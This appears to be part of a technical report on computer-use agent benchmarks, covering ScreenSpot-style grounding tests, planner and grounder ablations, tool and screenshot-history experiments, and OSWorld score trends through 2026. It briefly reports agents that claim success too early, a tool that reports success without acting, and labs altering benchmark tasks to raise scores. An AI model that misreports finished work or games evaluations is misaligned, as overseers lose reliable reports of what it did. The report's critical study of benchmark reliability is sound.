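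Tests on still screenshots avoid the problems of resets, live websites and scoring scripts. Every model gets the same picture, and a lab can run a thousand items in any order. The tests ScreenSpot, ScreenSpot-Pro and OSWorld-G differ mainly in where the screenshots come from and how small the targets are.

### ScreenSpot and its corrected version

In 2024, *SeeClick* introduced ScreenSpot, a test with 1,272 instructions for more than 600 screenshots from iPhones, Android phones, Macs, Windows computers and websites. Annotators picked common apps and actions, drew a box around each target and recorded whether it was text or an icon.

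GPT-4V found 16.2% of the targets, and SeeClick, a model trained for this task, found 53.4%. On desktop screenshots, SeeClick found 72.2% of the text targets but only 30.0% of the icons. Text targets often contain words from the instruction, but to find an icon, a model has to know what it means.

Some of the errors were in the test itself. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *OS-ATLAS*, found misspelled instructions, instructions for things that weren't in the screenshot, and boxes in the wrong place. They corrected about 11% of the items, according to *Measure Twice, Click Once* (2026), and released a new version, ScreenSpot-v2, with the same number of items. The strongest open models now score 93% to 96% on it, so it no longer distinguishes well between them.

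### Smaller targets in professional software

Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) argued in *ScreenSpot-Pro* that ScreenSpot was unrealistic because it used cropped parts of screens and ordinary apps. Their test has 1,581 instructions, each with its own full-screen image. The images come from 23 professional and office programs, including Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB, and from Windows, macOS and Linux themselves.

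People with at least five years' experience using a program collected the test's items while doing their normal work. When they pressed a shortcut key, a tool captured the screen and let them immediately draw the box and write the instruction. At least two annotators then reviewed each item.

According to Yang and colleagues, most ScreenSpot-v2 screenshots are smaller than 2560 by 1440 pixels. ScreenSpot-Pro screenshots go up to 5120 by 2880, and the average target takes up 0.07% of the image, compared with 2.01% in ScreenSpot. On a 3840-by-2160 screen, 0.07% is the area of a square 76 pixels wide. Shrinking the screenshot to 1280 by 720 makes that square about 25 pixels wide, smaller than one of the patches into which Claude divides an image.

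The best model in the original experiments, OS-Atlas-7B, scored 18.9%, and GPT-4o scored 0.8%. A few months later, *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reported 47.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a larger general model. The table shows how both did by type of software.

| Software | OS-Atlas-7B, text | OS-Atlas-7B, icons | Qwen2.5-VL-32B, text | Qwen2.5-VL-32B, icons |
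|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Programming | 33.1% | 1.4% | 74.0% | 21.4% |
| Creative | 28.8% | 2.8% | 61.1% | 13.3% |
| Engineering design | 12.2% | 4.7% | 38.1% | 15.6% |
| Scientific | 37.5% | 7.3% | 78.5% | 29.1% |
| Office | 33.9% | 5.7% | 76.3% | 37.7% |
| Operating systems | 27.1% | 4.5% | 55.1% | 27.0% |
| **All** | **28.1%** | **4.0%** | **63.2%** | **22.5%** |

Both models did far worse on icons in every category. Li and colleagues point out that developers of professional programs assume their users know the icons, and that many of them rarely appear on the web pages that models learned from.

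Image size also accounted for much of the difficulty. When OS-Atlas-7B was run again on a 1024-by-1024 crop around its first answer, its score rose from 18.9% to 40.2%. Crops of 512 by 512 raised it only to 25.1%, probably because they cut out too much of the surroundings. Some crops missed the target altogether. For example, when asked to "delete file or folder", the model chose a File tab in a background window, so the crop showed the wrong program.

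Li and colleagues raised the score to 48.1% by having GPT-4o suggest where to search. GPT-4o could rarely hit a target by itself, but it could predict that a delete button was probably in the file manager's toolbar.

Xie, Deng and colleagues object that ScreenSpot-Pro makes the task artificially hard with resolutions that people rarely use. They have a point, since the annotators turned off display scaling, which many people use to enlarge the controls on a high-resolution monitor. Testers can choose the resolution of a virtual machine, and OSWorld uses 1920 by 1080. A low score on ScreenSpot-Pro therefore doesn't mean a model would miss most buttons in OSWorld.

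### The best scores of 2026

Scores on ScreenSpot-Pro have since risen above 90%. OpenAI reports 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra without tools. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 92.8% with tools, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of the model's April 2026 system card. *Section 6* of that summary lists the tools as image cropping and a Python environment with image-processing libraries, so the model could enlarge parts of the screenshot before answering.

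| Model | Score | Settings |
|---|---:|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 92.8% | Cropping and Python |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% | No tools |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.3% | No tools; run on Mythos, a version with fewer safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.1% | Cropping and Python |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9% | No tools |

The top two scores differ by one or two items out of 1,581, and only one of the models could zoom in, so the scores don't show which model clicks better. OpenAI also reports each model's best result at any effort level (how much the model reasons before it answers). Picking the best of several runs on the same items tends to raise the score slightly.

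Small open models score much lower. *GroundGUI* (2026) lists 62.6% for Step-GUI-8B, a 2025 model. *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) reached 52.8% with a 7-billion-parameter model that zooms in repeatedly.

OpenAI gives no separate score for icons, but the overall score sets a lower limit on it. Icons make up 37.4% of the items, and GPT-6 Astra missed 7.3% of all items. Even if every miss was an icon, it would still have found about 80% of the icons, compared with 4% for the best model in the original experiments.

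### Screenshots from OSWorld runs

The screenshots in OSWorld-G are closer to what agents see in OSWorld. Xie, Deng and colleagues took them from earlier agents' runs, at 1280 by 720 or 1920 by 1080 pixels, and wrote 564 instructions for them. Annotators who knew the software checked the target boxes by trying the actions in the real programs. Each item took about half an hour.

Some instructions require the model to understand the layout. For example, "Close the top notification bar" is hard because several parts of the screen have similar close buttons. Others require fine control, such as placing the cursor between a word and the number after it. For these, the annotators drew a small box around the gap where a click would work.

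Another 54 instructions are impossible, such as one to open Firefox when there is no Firefox icon on the screen, and the right response to these is to refuse. The table gives results from 2025 for three of the models. An item can count toward more than one ability.

| Ability | Items | Seed1.5-VL | UI-TARS-72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Matching text | 268 | 73.9% | 69.4% | 59.8% |
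| Recognizing elements | 337 | 66.7% | 60.6% | 45.5% |
| Understanding layout | 252 | 69.6% | 62.9% | 49.0% |
| Fine control | 154 | 47.0% | 45.6% | 33.6% |
| Refusing | 54 | 18.5% | 0.0% | 38.9% |
| **All items** | **564** | **62.9%** | **57.1%** | **45.2%** |

Eight of the 13 models did not correctly refuse any of the 54 impossible instructions. The Jedi models refused only 4, even though Xie, Deng and colleagues had trained them on more than 2.6 million examples of such instructions. A model that always clicks can still score up to 90.4% on the whole test, so a high score can hide this weakness.

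The test also measures how much a model's knowledge of software matters. Xie, Deng and colleagues rewrote every instruction for someone who had hardly used a computer. For instance, they replaced a reference to the filter function with a description of the button with a funnel icon to the right of the search settings bar. Scores generally rose, and the larger Jedi model roughly caught up with UI-TARS-72B, which has about ten times as many parameters. Some of the original misses therefore came from not knowing what a control looked like. A planner could prevent some of these misses by describing controls by their appearance.

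### Correct clicks outside the box

All three tests accept only one region per instruction, but many interfaces offer several ways to do the same thing. In an online shop, a product's picture and its name usually open the same page. If the accepted region covers only the name, a click on the picture counts as a miss.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Click, Wrong Box*, measured how often this happens. They ran two web applications, a site for sharing code and an online shop, and carried out the clicks that three strong models had proposed. Their program recorded what each click did, such as opening a page or ticking a checkbox, and blocked any request that would have changed data on the server. They counted a click at point p in interface state s as correct if

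o(s, p) = o(s, target),

where o is the outcome. About one in five of the clicks that the box rule rejected on the code site were correct by this definition, and about one in three in the shop. Counting them raised each model's accuracy by about two percentage points.

A click on a still screenshot has no effect, so for ScreenSpot-v2 the researchers judged by eye whether clicks marked as misses would have worked. In a sample of 360 from 11 models, 6.4% would have. The share was 14.4% on web pages but only about 1% on phones and desktops, where a control usually has a single clickable area.

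The box rule lowers the scores of strong models more, because a larger share of their rejected clicks land on duplicates of the target. In the sample, 20.6% of rejected clicks involving the three strongest models were correct, compared with 2.9% of those from small models alone. Yuan and colleagues estimate that the rule lowers ScreenSpot-v2 scores by 0.2 to 1.8 points, depending on the model. In 29 recent papers, the median gap between a new model and the best earlier one of its size was 1.15 points. Retraining one model with a different random seed changed its score by up to 2.6 points. A one-point lead on ScreenSpot-v2 is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

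Label errors also remain. Yuan and colleagues found five items in ScreenSpot-v2 that probably have a wrong label, including one where the model followed the instruction but the labeled box was around a different control. Newer tests need the same checks. When Jahin and Parvez asked five people to review 196 items from their test of spatial instructions, a majority rejected 11 as unclear. If 3% of ScreenSpot-Pro's items were faulty, they could account for about 40% of GPT-6 Astra's errors.

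### Newer tests of particular weaknesses

Some researchers have added more software. *UI-Zoomer* (2026) describes UI-Vision, which covers 83 desktop applications, and MMBench-GUI has 8,123 tasks across six platforms.

Other tests change one thing at a time to find out why models miss. *ScreenHaystack* (2026) places the same artificial icon at each point of a 40-by-40 grid on a high-resolution screenshot. The icon and the instruction stay the same, so if a model finds the icon in the center but not near an edge, the cause is the position. Each model had its own areas of persistently low accuracy, which a single average score hides. *GlassGround* (2026) lists similar tests. WinDeskGround partly covers the target's window with another window, and GUI-Perturbed changes the layout and the wording of the instruction.

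### What a still image can't test

On a live desktop, an agent may have to hover over a menu, open a submenu or scroll down a long page before the right control is visible. The usual tests leave this out because the target is already in the screenshot. A newer test, IGG, includes targets that appear only after an interaction.

The box rule also ignores what kind of click the agent makes. A right click and a double click at the same point get the same score, though one may open a menu and the other a file. A test that asks for a single point can't measure drags. The screenshot never changes while the model is choosing where to click. *OSWORLD 2.0* includes tasks in which the screen changes between the agent's observation and its action, so a coordinate that was correct in the screenshot can be wrong by the time the agent clicks.

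*MedSPOT* (2026) tests sequences of clicks in medical software, which is closer to real use. But its images come from recordings of people using the software, so a wrong click doesn't lead to a different screen.

A still-image test therefore can't show whether an agent recovers from a miss. Suppose a task needs ten clicks and the agent hits each target 92.7% of the time, with independent errors. If any miss ruins the task, the agent succeeds only 47% of the time. If it notices every miss and can retry once with the same accuracy, it succeeds 95% of the time. In practice, a model may miss the same icon twice for the same reason, and some misses do more harm than others. Clicking an empty part of the window wastes a turn, while clicking Delete instead of Rename may lose a file.

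### What a high score does establish

A model that scores above 90% on ScreenSpot-Pro can find most controls in crowded professional software when told which one to find. If an agent using that model fails an ordinary desktop task, inaccurate clicking is not the first explanation to check, as long as the scaffold converts the coordinates correctly. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) diagnosed 122 genuine failures by web and desktop agents and found that errors in planning and in checking results outnumbered errors in carrying out actions, which include wrong clicks.

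OpenAI's own results show that the two kinds of score can be only loosely related. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the ScreenSpot-Pro score rose 15.8 points, from 76.9% to 92.7%, while the partial score on OSWorld 2.0's offline tasks rose 6.9 points, from 65.7% to 72.6%. Better clicking may have caused some of the OSWorld gain, but the newer model also differs in its reasoning, coding and memory.

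## Experiments that change what the agent sees or which model clicks

Researchers measure how much each part of an agent matters by keeping the tasks fixed and changing one part at a time, such as the agent's input or the model that picks the click coordinates.

### Screenshots, trees and numbered boxes in 2024

Xie and colleagues gave models different kinds of input on the same 369 OSWorld tasks. The table shows the share of tasks that four of the models completed.

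| Model | Accessibility tree only | Screenshot only | Screenshot and tree | Set-of-Mark |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4V | not tested | 5.26% | 12.17% | 11.77% |
| GPT-4o | 11.36% | 5.03% | 11.21% | 4.59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.81% | 5.40% | 5.10% | 7.79% |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 2.42% | 4.41% | 6.72% |

GPT-4V's score more than doubled when it received the tree as well as the screenshot. The tree gives each element's name and position, so it could have helped the model recognize buttons, locate them, or both. GPT-4o did about as well with the tree alone as with both, so adding the screenshot made no measurable difference.

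Set-of-Mark, which numbers the elements on the screenshot, had mixed results. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did best with it, while GPT-4o did slightly worse than with a plain screenshot. Xie and colleagues suspected that crowded screens, such as a spreadsheet full of cells, produced too many boxes. GPT-4V's results don't clearly support this. Its score on office tasks was higher with Set-of-Mark than with the screenshot and tree (8.55% against 6.99%), but its score on Ubuntu system tasks was half as high. Each difference amounts to only about two tasks.

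### Smaller images, longer histories and moved windows

To test the effect of resolution, Xie and colleagues shrank the screenshots to between 80% and 20% of their original width and height. They used a tenth of the benchmark, about 37 tasks, so each task changed the success rate by almost three percentage points. With plain screenshots, GPT-4V did better as the images got larger.

However, the model still had to answer in full-size screen coordinates, so with an image shrunk to 40%, it had to find the button and multiply its position by 2.5. Set-of-Mark needs no such conversion, and with it the model scored better on the 40% image than on the full-size one. Its score dropped clearly only at 20%. Some of the loss with plain screenshots may therefore have come from the conversion rather than from missing detail.

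Another test on a tenth of the tasks varied how many earlier observations and actions the model received. More history helped when the model received Set-of-Mark input, which includes text about each element, but not when it received only screenshots. Xie and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were poor at using a series of images.

They also changed the starting layout of 28 tasks on which the agent did relatively well, succeeding 50.79% of the time. They moved the windows, shrank them to their minimum size, or covered the screen with irrelevant programs. Success fell by 60% to 80%, which would leave it at roughly 10% to 20%. The agent sometimes switched to the right window but failed to maximize it.

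Choosing tasks that an agent has already done well on tends to inflate its starting score, because some of those successes were luck. This could explain part of the drop, but probably not most of it. People rarely arrange their windows as neatly as a benchmark does, so a score from one fixed layout can overstate how well an agent would do on a real desktop. The test is too old to show how much this affects current models.

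Xie and colleagues also compared GPT-4V's performance on two operating systems. Using screenshots, it completed 4.88% of tasks on Ubuntu and 2.55% on Windows, and the results had a correlation of 0.7. They took this as a sign that lessons from one system apply to the other. But if both figures cover the 43 tasks adapted for Windows, the correlation rests on only about two successes on Ubuntu and one on Windows.

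### Separating the planner from the grounder

In July 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 23.0% on OSWorld-Verified by itself. *GTA1* (Savarese, Xiong and Li, 2025) used o3 as the planner, added a 7-billion-parameter grounding model to choose where to click, and reached 53.1%. The scaffold also changed in other ways, so better clicking may not account for all 30 points.

At each turn, GTA1 samples several possible actions from the planner, and a judge, which can be the same model as the planner, picks the best. The grounder then finds where to click. GTA1 also uses the action set of another agent, Agent S2, which includes commands for filling spreadsheet cells and selecting a passage of text.

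Savarese and colleagues found that going from one proposal to eight on the original OSWorld raised the score from 43.4% to 45.2% with a limit of 100 turns, and from 41.3% to 43.4% with a limit of 50. The extra proposals therefore added about two points, so most of the 30-point gap must have come from the grounder, the action set, the prompts or some combination.

In the experiment that best isolates clicking, Xie, Deng and colleagues paired an older planner, GPT-4o, with their Jedi grounders in a scaffold with no other specialized parts.

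| Planner | Grounder | Turn limit | OSWorld | Windows Agent Arena |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | None (GPT-4o alone) | not given | 5.0% | 9.4% |
| GPT-4o | Aguvis-72B | 15 | 17.0% | not given |
| GPT-4o | Jedi-3B | 15 | 22.4% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o | Jedi-7B | 15 | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4o | Jedi-7B | 100 | 27.0% | 33.7% |

The rise from 5.0% to 22.7% is strong evidence that poor clicking was limiting GPT-4o's score. The Aguvis score comes from an earlier paper, so its scaffold may have differed. The two Jedi models' OSWorld scores at 15 turns differed by less than the variation between runs. The last 4.3 points came from a longer turn limit, so the paper's headline improvement "from 5% to 27%" reflects both better clicking and more turns.

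With stronger planners, better clicking made less difference. Savarese and colleagues tested two planners with two sizes of their grounder on OSWorld-Verified:

| Planner | GTA1-7B | GTA1-32B |
|---|---:|---:|
| o3 | 53.1% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5 | 61.0% | 63.4% |

The larger grounder scored 13.5 points higher on ScreenSpot-Pro but added only about 2.3 points here. Replacing o3 with GPT-5 as the planner added about eight points, although GPT-5 also became the judge. On Windows Agent Arena, the same change of planner raised the score by 1.3 points with the smaller grounder and lowered it by 0.6 with the larger one. The benefit of a better planner therefore depends on the tasks.

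A still-image test can also miss an improvement in the grounder. Savarese and colleagues trained one version to reason before clicking and another to answer directly. The two versions did about equally well on recorded phone screens, but on live AndroidWorld tasks the reasoning version scored 44% and the other 39%. On the live tasks, the reasoning version also received the overall goal and the earlier actions, which gave it more to reason about.

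In *Agent S2*, Agashe, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested using different grounders for different jobs. Their planner can send a target to a visual model, to a text-recognition program that finds the first and last words of a passage, or to a program that writes directly into spreadsheet cells. On a sample of 65 OSWorld tasks with a 50-turn limit, this mixture raised success from 33.85% to 38.46%. Revising the plan after every subgoal, instead of only after a failure, added 6.15 percentage points. These gains are only three and four tasks, respectively, so they are suggestive at best.

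Agashe and colleagues also found that small specialized models could beat the much larger Claude 3.7 Sonnet at visual grounding. Planning errors outnumbered grounding errors in the failed runs they analyzed, the reverse of the pattern in the 2024 agents.

### How many screenshots to keep

Old screenshots help an agent remember what it saw in other windows, but the model has to process them again at every turn. If each image takes 2,000 tokens, an agent that keeps all of them processes about 2.6 million image tokens over 50 turns. Keeping only the latest four reduces the total to about 390,000.

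Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Screenshots or Tools?*, compared keeping four screenshots with keeping two on 309 OSWorld tasks. They used Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small model that reasons before it answers, and averaged the results of five runs. Keeping two screenshots instead of four cut the input from 337,000 to 226,000 tokens per task, but the success rate fell from 34.5% to 30.6%.

Part of this loss may come from the model's unfamiliarity with working from fewer screenshots. Fan and colleagues also tried keeping two screenshots and leaving out the image after each successful tool call. When they trained the model under this rule, it matched the original model's accuracy on the 235 tasks outside its training set at about half the input cost. A score with fewer screenshots can therefore understate what a model could do after training on such input.

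Keeping fewer screenshots doesn't always save tokens, either. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, which keeps up to ten screenshots by default, on 51 tasks. It reports that with a smaller limit, the average run grew from 67.1 to 78.0 steps and total token use rose from 1.64 to 1.76 million, because the agent spent extra steps looking at things again. Success fell from 35.3% to 33.3%, a difference of one task.

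Another way to save tokens is to remove the parts of each screenshot that haven't changed. In *ReVision*, Abaskohi, He and colleagues (2026) found that 56.2% of the image patches in OSWorld runs repeated from one screenshot to the next. They trained a small component to compare matching patches and drop the repeats. With five screenshots in the history, this cut token use by 46% on average across three benchmarks and raised success by 3%.

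The comparison may favor their method. The baseline had the same training, but Abaskohi and colleagues switched off patch removal when they tested it, so it received fuller images than it had learned to use. This mismatch might affect the measured gain in success, though not the token saving.

Recent agents differ widely in how many screenshots they keep. The Kimi agent in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a test of agents' speed, keeps the current screenshot and the two before it. The agent in *Qwen-CUA* (2026) keeps up to 20. Past that limit, it replaces the ten oldest images with a short text marker but keeps the reasoning and actions that went with them. Removing ten at once takes less computation than removing one per turn, because the start of the prompt stays the same for ten turns and the computer can reuse its earlier calculations.

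### Adding tools

Tools can replace a series of clicks with a single command. Installing an extension in VS Code takes at least four actions through the interface but only one tool call. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) added 158 such tools to OSWorld through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. At each turn, an agent could call a tool or use the mouse and keyboard. The table gives averages of three runs with a limit of 50 turns.

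| Agent | Mouse and keyboard only | With tools added |
|---|---:|---:|
| o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.8% | 39.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.3% |
| Agent S2.5, with o3 and a separate grounder | 47.1% | 49.5% |

The weakest agents gained the most from the tools. By itself, o3 gained 12.4 points, but it gained only 2.4 inside Agent S2.5, where another model found the places to click. This suggests that the tools helped o3 mainly by making up for its poor clicking.

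These gains may not carry over fully to new tasks. To make some of the tools, Jia and colleagues had o3 write code to solve OSWorld's own tasks and turned 72 working solutions into tools. Reviewers then removed tools that were too specific to one task, but the rest could still suit this benchmark unusually well.

Giving an agent more tools can also lower its score. The scaffold normally shows only the tools relevant to the current application. When Jia and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 tools, its score with a 15-turn limit fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. They attribute the drop to the long list of descriptions, which made the model less likely to use tools.

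Fan and colleagues found that the same tools raised the score of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking from 30.5% to 34.5% but lowered the score of the Instruct version, which doesn't write out its reasoning first, from 25.4% to 19.5%. The Instruct version didn't use helpful tools, sometimes made up tool names, and more often reported success too early.

But much of the change did not come from using tools. The Thinking model's scores rose in Chrome, GIMP, Thunderbird and VLC, although it never called a tool in any of them. Its results by application imply that these four programs account for 28 of its 62 extra successes over the five runs, or 45%. About three-quarters of the Instruct model's net loss also came from programs where it called no tools, including the spreadsheet program. Adding tool descriptions to the prompt may itself have changed how the models behaved, and some of the difference may be chance.

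When Fan and colleagues rewarded tool use during training, the share of spreadsheet tasks with a tool call rose from 3% to 33%, but accuracy on tasks outside the training set didn't improve. Many calls ran without an error and achieved nothing. They checked 23 calls to one find-and-replace tool, and none made the intended change. The tool could report success even when it had found no matching text.

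### Small errors over a long task

Suppose each action has a 98% chance of being right, errors are independent, and any error ruins the task. The chance of finishing a task of n actions is then

P = 0.98ⁿ.

P is about 55% for 30 actions and about 0.2% for 318. To finish half of the 318-action tasks, an agent would need to get 99.8% of its actions right. By this calculation, a small improvement in clicking would let an agent finish many more long tasks.

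Real agents can recover from many errors. If an agent opens the wrong menu, it can close it and try again, and OSWorld scores only the final state. Let r be the share of errors that the agent notices and repairs. The formula becomes

P = (1 − 0.02 × (1 − r))ⁿ.

| Share of errors repaired | 30 actions | 318 actions |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 55% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 74% | 4% |
| 90% | 94% | 53% |
| 99% | 99% | 94% |

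Repairs take extra turns, which is one reason a higher turn limit helps. Agashe and colleagues examined 29 OSWorld tasks that Agent S2 failed with 15 turns but completed with 50. Some needed more than 15 actions. In others, the agent looked for a control in several places, tried a different way of using it, or went back to fix something it had missed.

An agent can't repair an error it doesn't notice, such as a find-and-replace command that reports success without changing anything. Some errors also lead to others. Xie and colleagues describe agents from 2024 that clicked the wrong place repeatedly until they ran out of turns, or opened a pop-up by accident and couldn't get back. Because these errors aren't independent, even the second formula is only a rough guide.

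An agent's click accuracy also cannot be calculated from its success rate alone. Under these assumptions, an agent that gets 98% of its actions right and repairs no errors finishes 55% of 30-action tasks, and so does one that gets 90% right but repairs four out of five errors.

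## Scores on full OSWorld runs, 2024 to 2026

The best agent that Xie and colleagues tested in April 2024 completed 12.24% of OSWorld's tasks. By August 2026, the top verified score was 90.2%.

The table shows the record score over time. Most of the later figures come from two lists. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) is the company's copy of the OSWorld team's workbook as it stood on August 7, 2026. Steel.dev's list mainly collects scores that developers announced, with their settings where possible.

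| Date | Agent | Score | Turn limit | Source of the score |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| April 2024 | Best of the original agents | 12.24% | 15 | OSWorld team |
| July 2025 | CoACT-1 | 60.76% | 150 | OSWorld team |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 100 | Verified list |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, ten attempts | 72.6% | 100 | Verified list |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | not given | Developer |
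| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | 100 | Developer |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 85.0% | 100 | Developer |
| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | 100 | Verified list |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 100 | Verified list |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | 86.1% | not given | Developer |

The first row is for the original tasks and the rest are for OSWorld-Verified, so the rise from 12% to 61% includes the effect of the repairs. For Opus 4.8, *OSWORLD 2.0* gives 83.5% and Anthropic's system card, the technical report published with the model, gives 83.4%, a difference of about a third of one task.

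Alibaba (2026) launched Qwen3.8-Max, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, on August 3 and listed its score as 86.1% in the launch table. Steel.dev used that score and still ranked the model first in October because its list doesn't include the Intelligence-Indeed Agent.

### Verified scores and developers' own scores

XLANG Lab started the verified list because each laboratory kept its own copy of the environment, and some changed tasks in ways that raised their scores. To get a verified score, a developer gives XLANG Lab its agent code, and the lab runs it and publishes recordings of the runs. The developer has to let the lab disclose the code but can keep access to the model private.

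Xie and colleagues also verify scores from trusted institutions that run the test themselves and send in their monitoring data and recordings. A verified score can therefore mean that the team inspected a run rather than repeated it, and Yutori's copy doesn't show which check each score received.

Four models have both kinds of score:

| Model | Developer's score | Verified list |
|---|---:|---:|
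| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% | 62.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 72.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% | 86.0% |

The scores in three of the pairs are close. Sonnet 4.6's two scores differ by 6.4 points, or about 23 tasks. Its verified run dates from March 2026, while the developer's score comes from a scaffold that Anthropic revised in May.

Anthropic fixed a bug in the zoom tool that occurred when the model combined zooming with other actions in one turn, and it raised the output limit per turn from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. It then retested its older models and concluded that it had been underreporting their scores. According to Steel.dev, Claude Mythos Preview went from 79.6% to 85.4%. The model itself was unchanged, but it passed about 21 more tasks. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 attributes the correction to the bug fix and the higher limit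 but doesn't separate their effects.

This makes it risky to compare developers' scores. R&D World (2026), a trade publication, lists OpenAI's figure of 78.7% for GPT-5.5 next to Anthropic's 83.4% for Opus 4.8. The 4.7-point gap is smaller than Anthropic's gain from repairing its own scaffold. A similar fault in OpenAI's scaffold could account for the whole gap, though there is no sign that one existed.

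### How much the turn limit matters

Yutori's list includes several agents that the team tested with different limits:

| Agent | 15 turns | 50 turns | 100 turns |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| o3 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 26.0% | 31.3% | 30.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 39.0% | 44.9% | 45.0% |
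| Agent S2.5 with o3 | 39.0% | 54.2% | 56.0% |
| CoACT-1 | 39.8% | 56.4% | 59.9% |

Allowing agents 50 turns instead of 15 raised their scores by 5 to 17 points. Raising the limit from 50 to 100 usually added little, and two agents scored slightly lower, probably by chance, since most of these figures come from a single run. CoACT-1 gained less than one additional point when allowed 150 turns.

The 2024 agents had 15 turns and most current ones have 100, which explains part of the rise in scores since then but can't explain most of it. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general model from early 2025, scored 4.4% with 15 turns and 5.0% with 100. An agent that has gone off track by turn 15 usually doesn't recover when given more turns.

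### Several attempts at the same task

Anthropic's 83.4% is the average of five runs, with one attempt per task in each run. Averaging reduces random variation in the score but does not raise it.

In its strongest version, Agent S3 tries each task ten times and chooses one result to submit, without seeing the evaluator's scores. With GPT-5, this raised its verified score from 62.6% to 69.9%. With Claude Opus 4.5, it scored 66.0% in a single attempt and 72.6% with ten attempts and GPT-5 added to the system.

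A more generous rule would count a task as passed if any attempt succeeded. If an agent had a 62.6% chance on every task, its chance of at least one success in ten would be

1 − (1 − 0.626)¹⁰ ≈ 99.99%.

Real agents would score lower, because they fail some tasks every time. But the rule would still inflate their scores, since a user has no evaluator to identify the successful attempt. Agent S3's method is fairer, but it costs about ten times as much and needs ten copies of the computer in the same starting state. That is easy to arrange with virtual machines but much harder with a real email account.

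### Models, training and scaffolds

The verified list also makes it possible to hold much of the setup fixed and follow one company's models. These Claude models all worked through the screen, without separate code actions or the accessibility tree, and had 100 turns:

| Model | Date of result | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | July 2025 | 35.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | July 2025 | 41.4% |
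| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March 2026 | 72.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 86.0% |

The program that runs the models may have improved over the year, and later models may have had more thinking time. But scores rose 50 points with the same turn limit and one attempt per task, which is good evidence that most of the gain came from better models.

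It is much harder to tell why the models improved. In its 2025 announcement, XLANG Lab mainly credits large collections of recordings of people using computers. But it also reports that the leading agents were scaffolds built around reasoning models such as o3, which had no specific training in computer use. The announcement includes no experiment measuring how much worse a model performs when trained without the recordings.

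A closer comparison for reasoning pairs the same grounder, Jedi-7B, with two planners. At 100 turns, it scored 29.3% with GPT-4o as the planner and 51.0% with o3. Going from 15 to 100 turns added 8.6 points with o3 and 2.5 with GPT-4o. Reasoning is probably a large part of the 22-point gap between the planners, but o3 differs from GPT-4o in other ways too.

OpenAI's January 2025 Computer-Using Agent scored 32.6% with 50 turns, while GPT-4o alone scored about 5%. Steel.dev says the agent combines GPT-4o's vision with reasoning trained through reinforcement learning. OpenAI has not published a version trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so the whole gain can't be attributed to reinforcement learning.

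In October 2025, the company TheAGI reported a score of 76.26% for OSAgent, which it had trained with reinforcement learning on OSWorld's virtual machines and in browser environments. That was far above any verified score at the time. Training on the benchmark's own machines can teach an agent where things are on that desktop, so I expect some of the gain to disappear on an unfamiliar one. Steel.dev doesn't record whether the training used the test tasks.

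The effect of a scaffold varies even with one model. By itself, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 66.3% in Anthropic's test. The verified list has it in four scaffolds, with one attempt per task:

| Scaffold around Opus 4.5 | Can act through code | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| Agent S3 | Yes | 66.0% |
| UiPath Screen Agent | No | 67.1% |
| HIPPO Agent | Yes | 74.5% |
| VLAA-GUI | Yes | 76.3% |

Two of the scaffolds added about 8 and 10 points, and the other two made almost no difference. Code alone doesn't explain the difference, because Agent S3 had it too. A developer may also be able to get some of these gains by fixing its own scaffold. For example, Pointer Agent scored 81.5% with Sonnet 4.6, which is 9.4 points above the model's verified score but only 3 above Anthropic's revised score.

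These contributions can't simply be added together, because they affect one another. A better planner makes extra turns more useful, and a grounder that helps a model with poor aim does little for one that already clicks accurately.

### How large the sampling error is

A benchmark score is an estimate of how an agent would do on other tasks of the same kind. If the tasks are treated as a random sample of n from a larger set, a score of p has a standard error of

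SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% on 361 tasks, which gives a standard error of 1.96 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.8 points, either way, from 79.6% to 87.2%.

A gap between two agents is less certain still, because both scores have an error:

SE of the gap = √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

The table applies this to some current scores, assuming 361 tasks for each agent.

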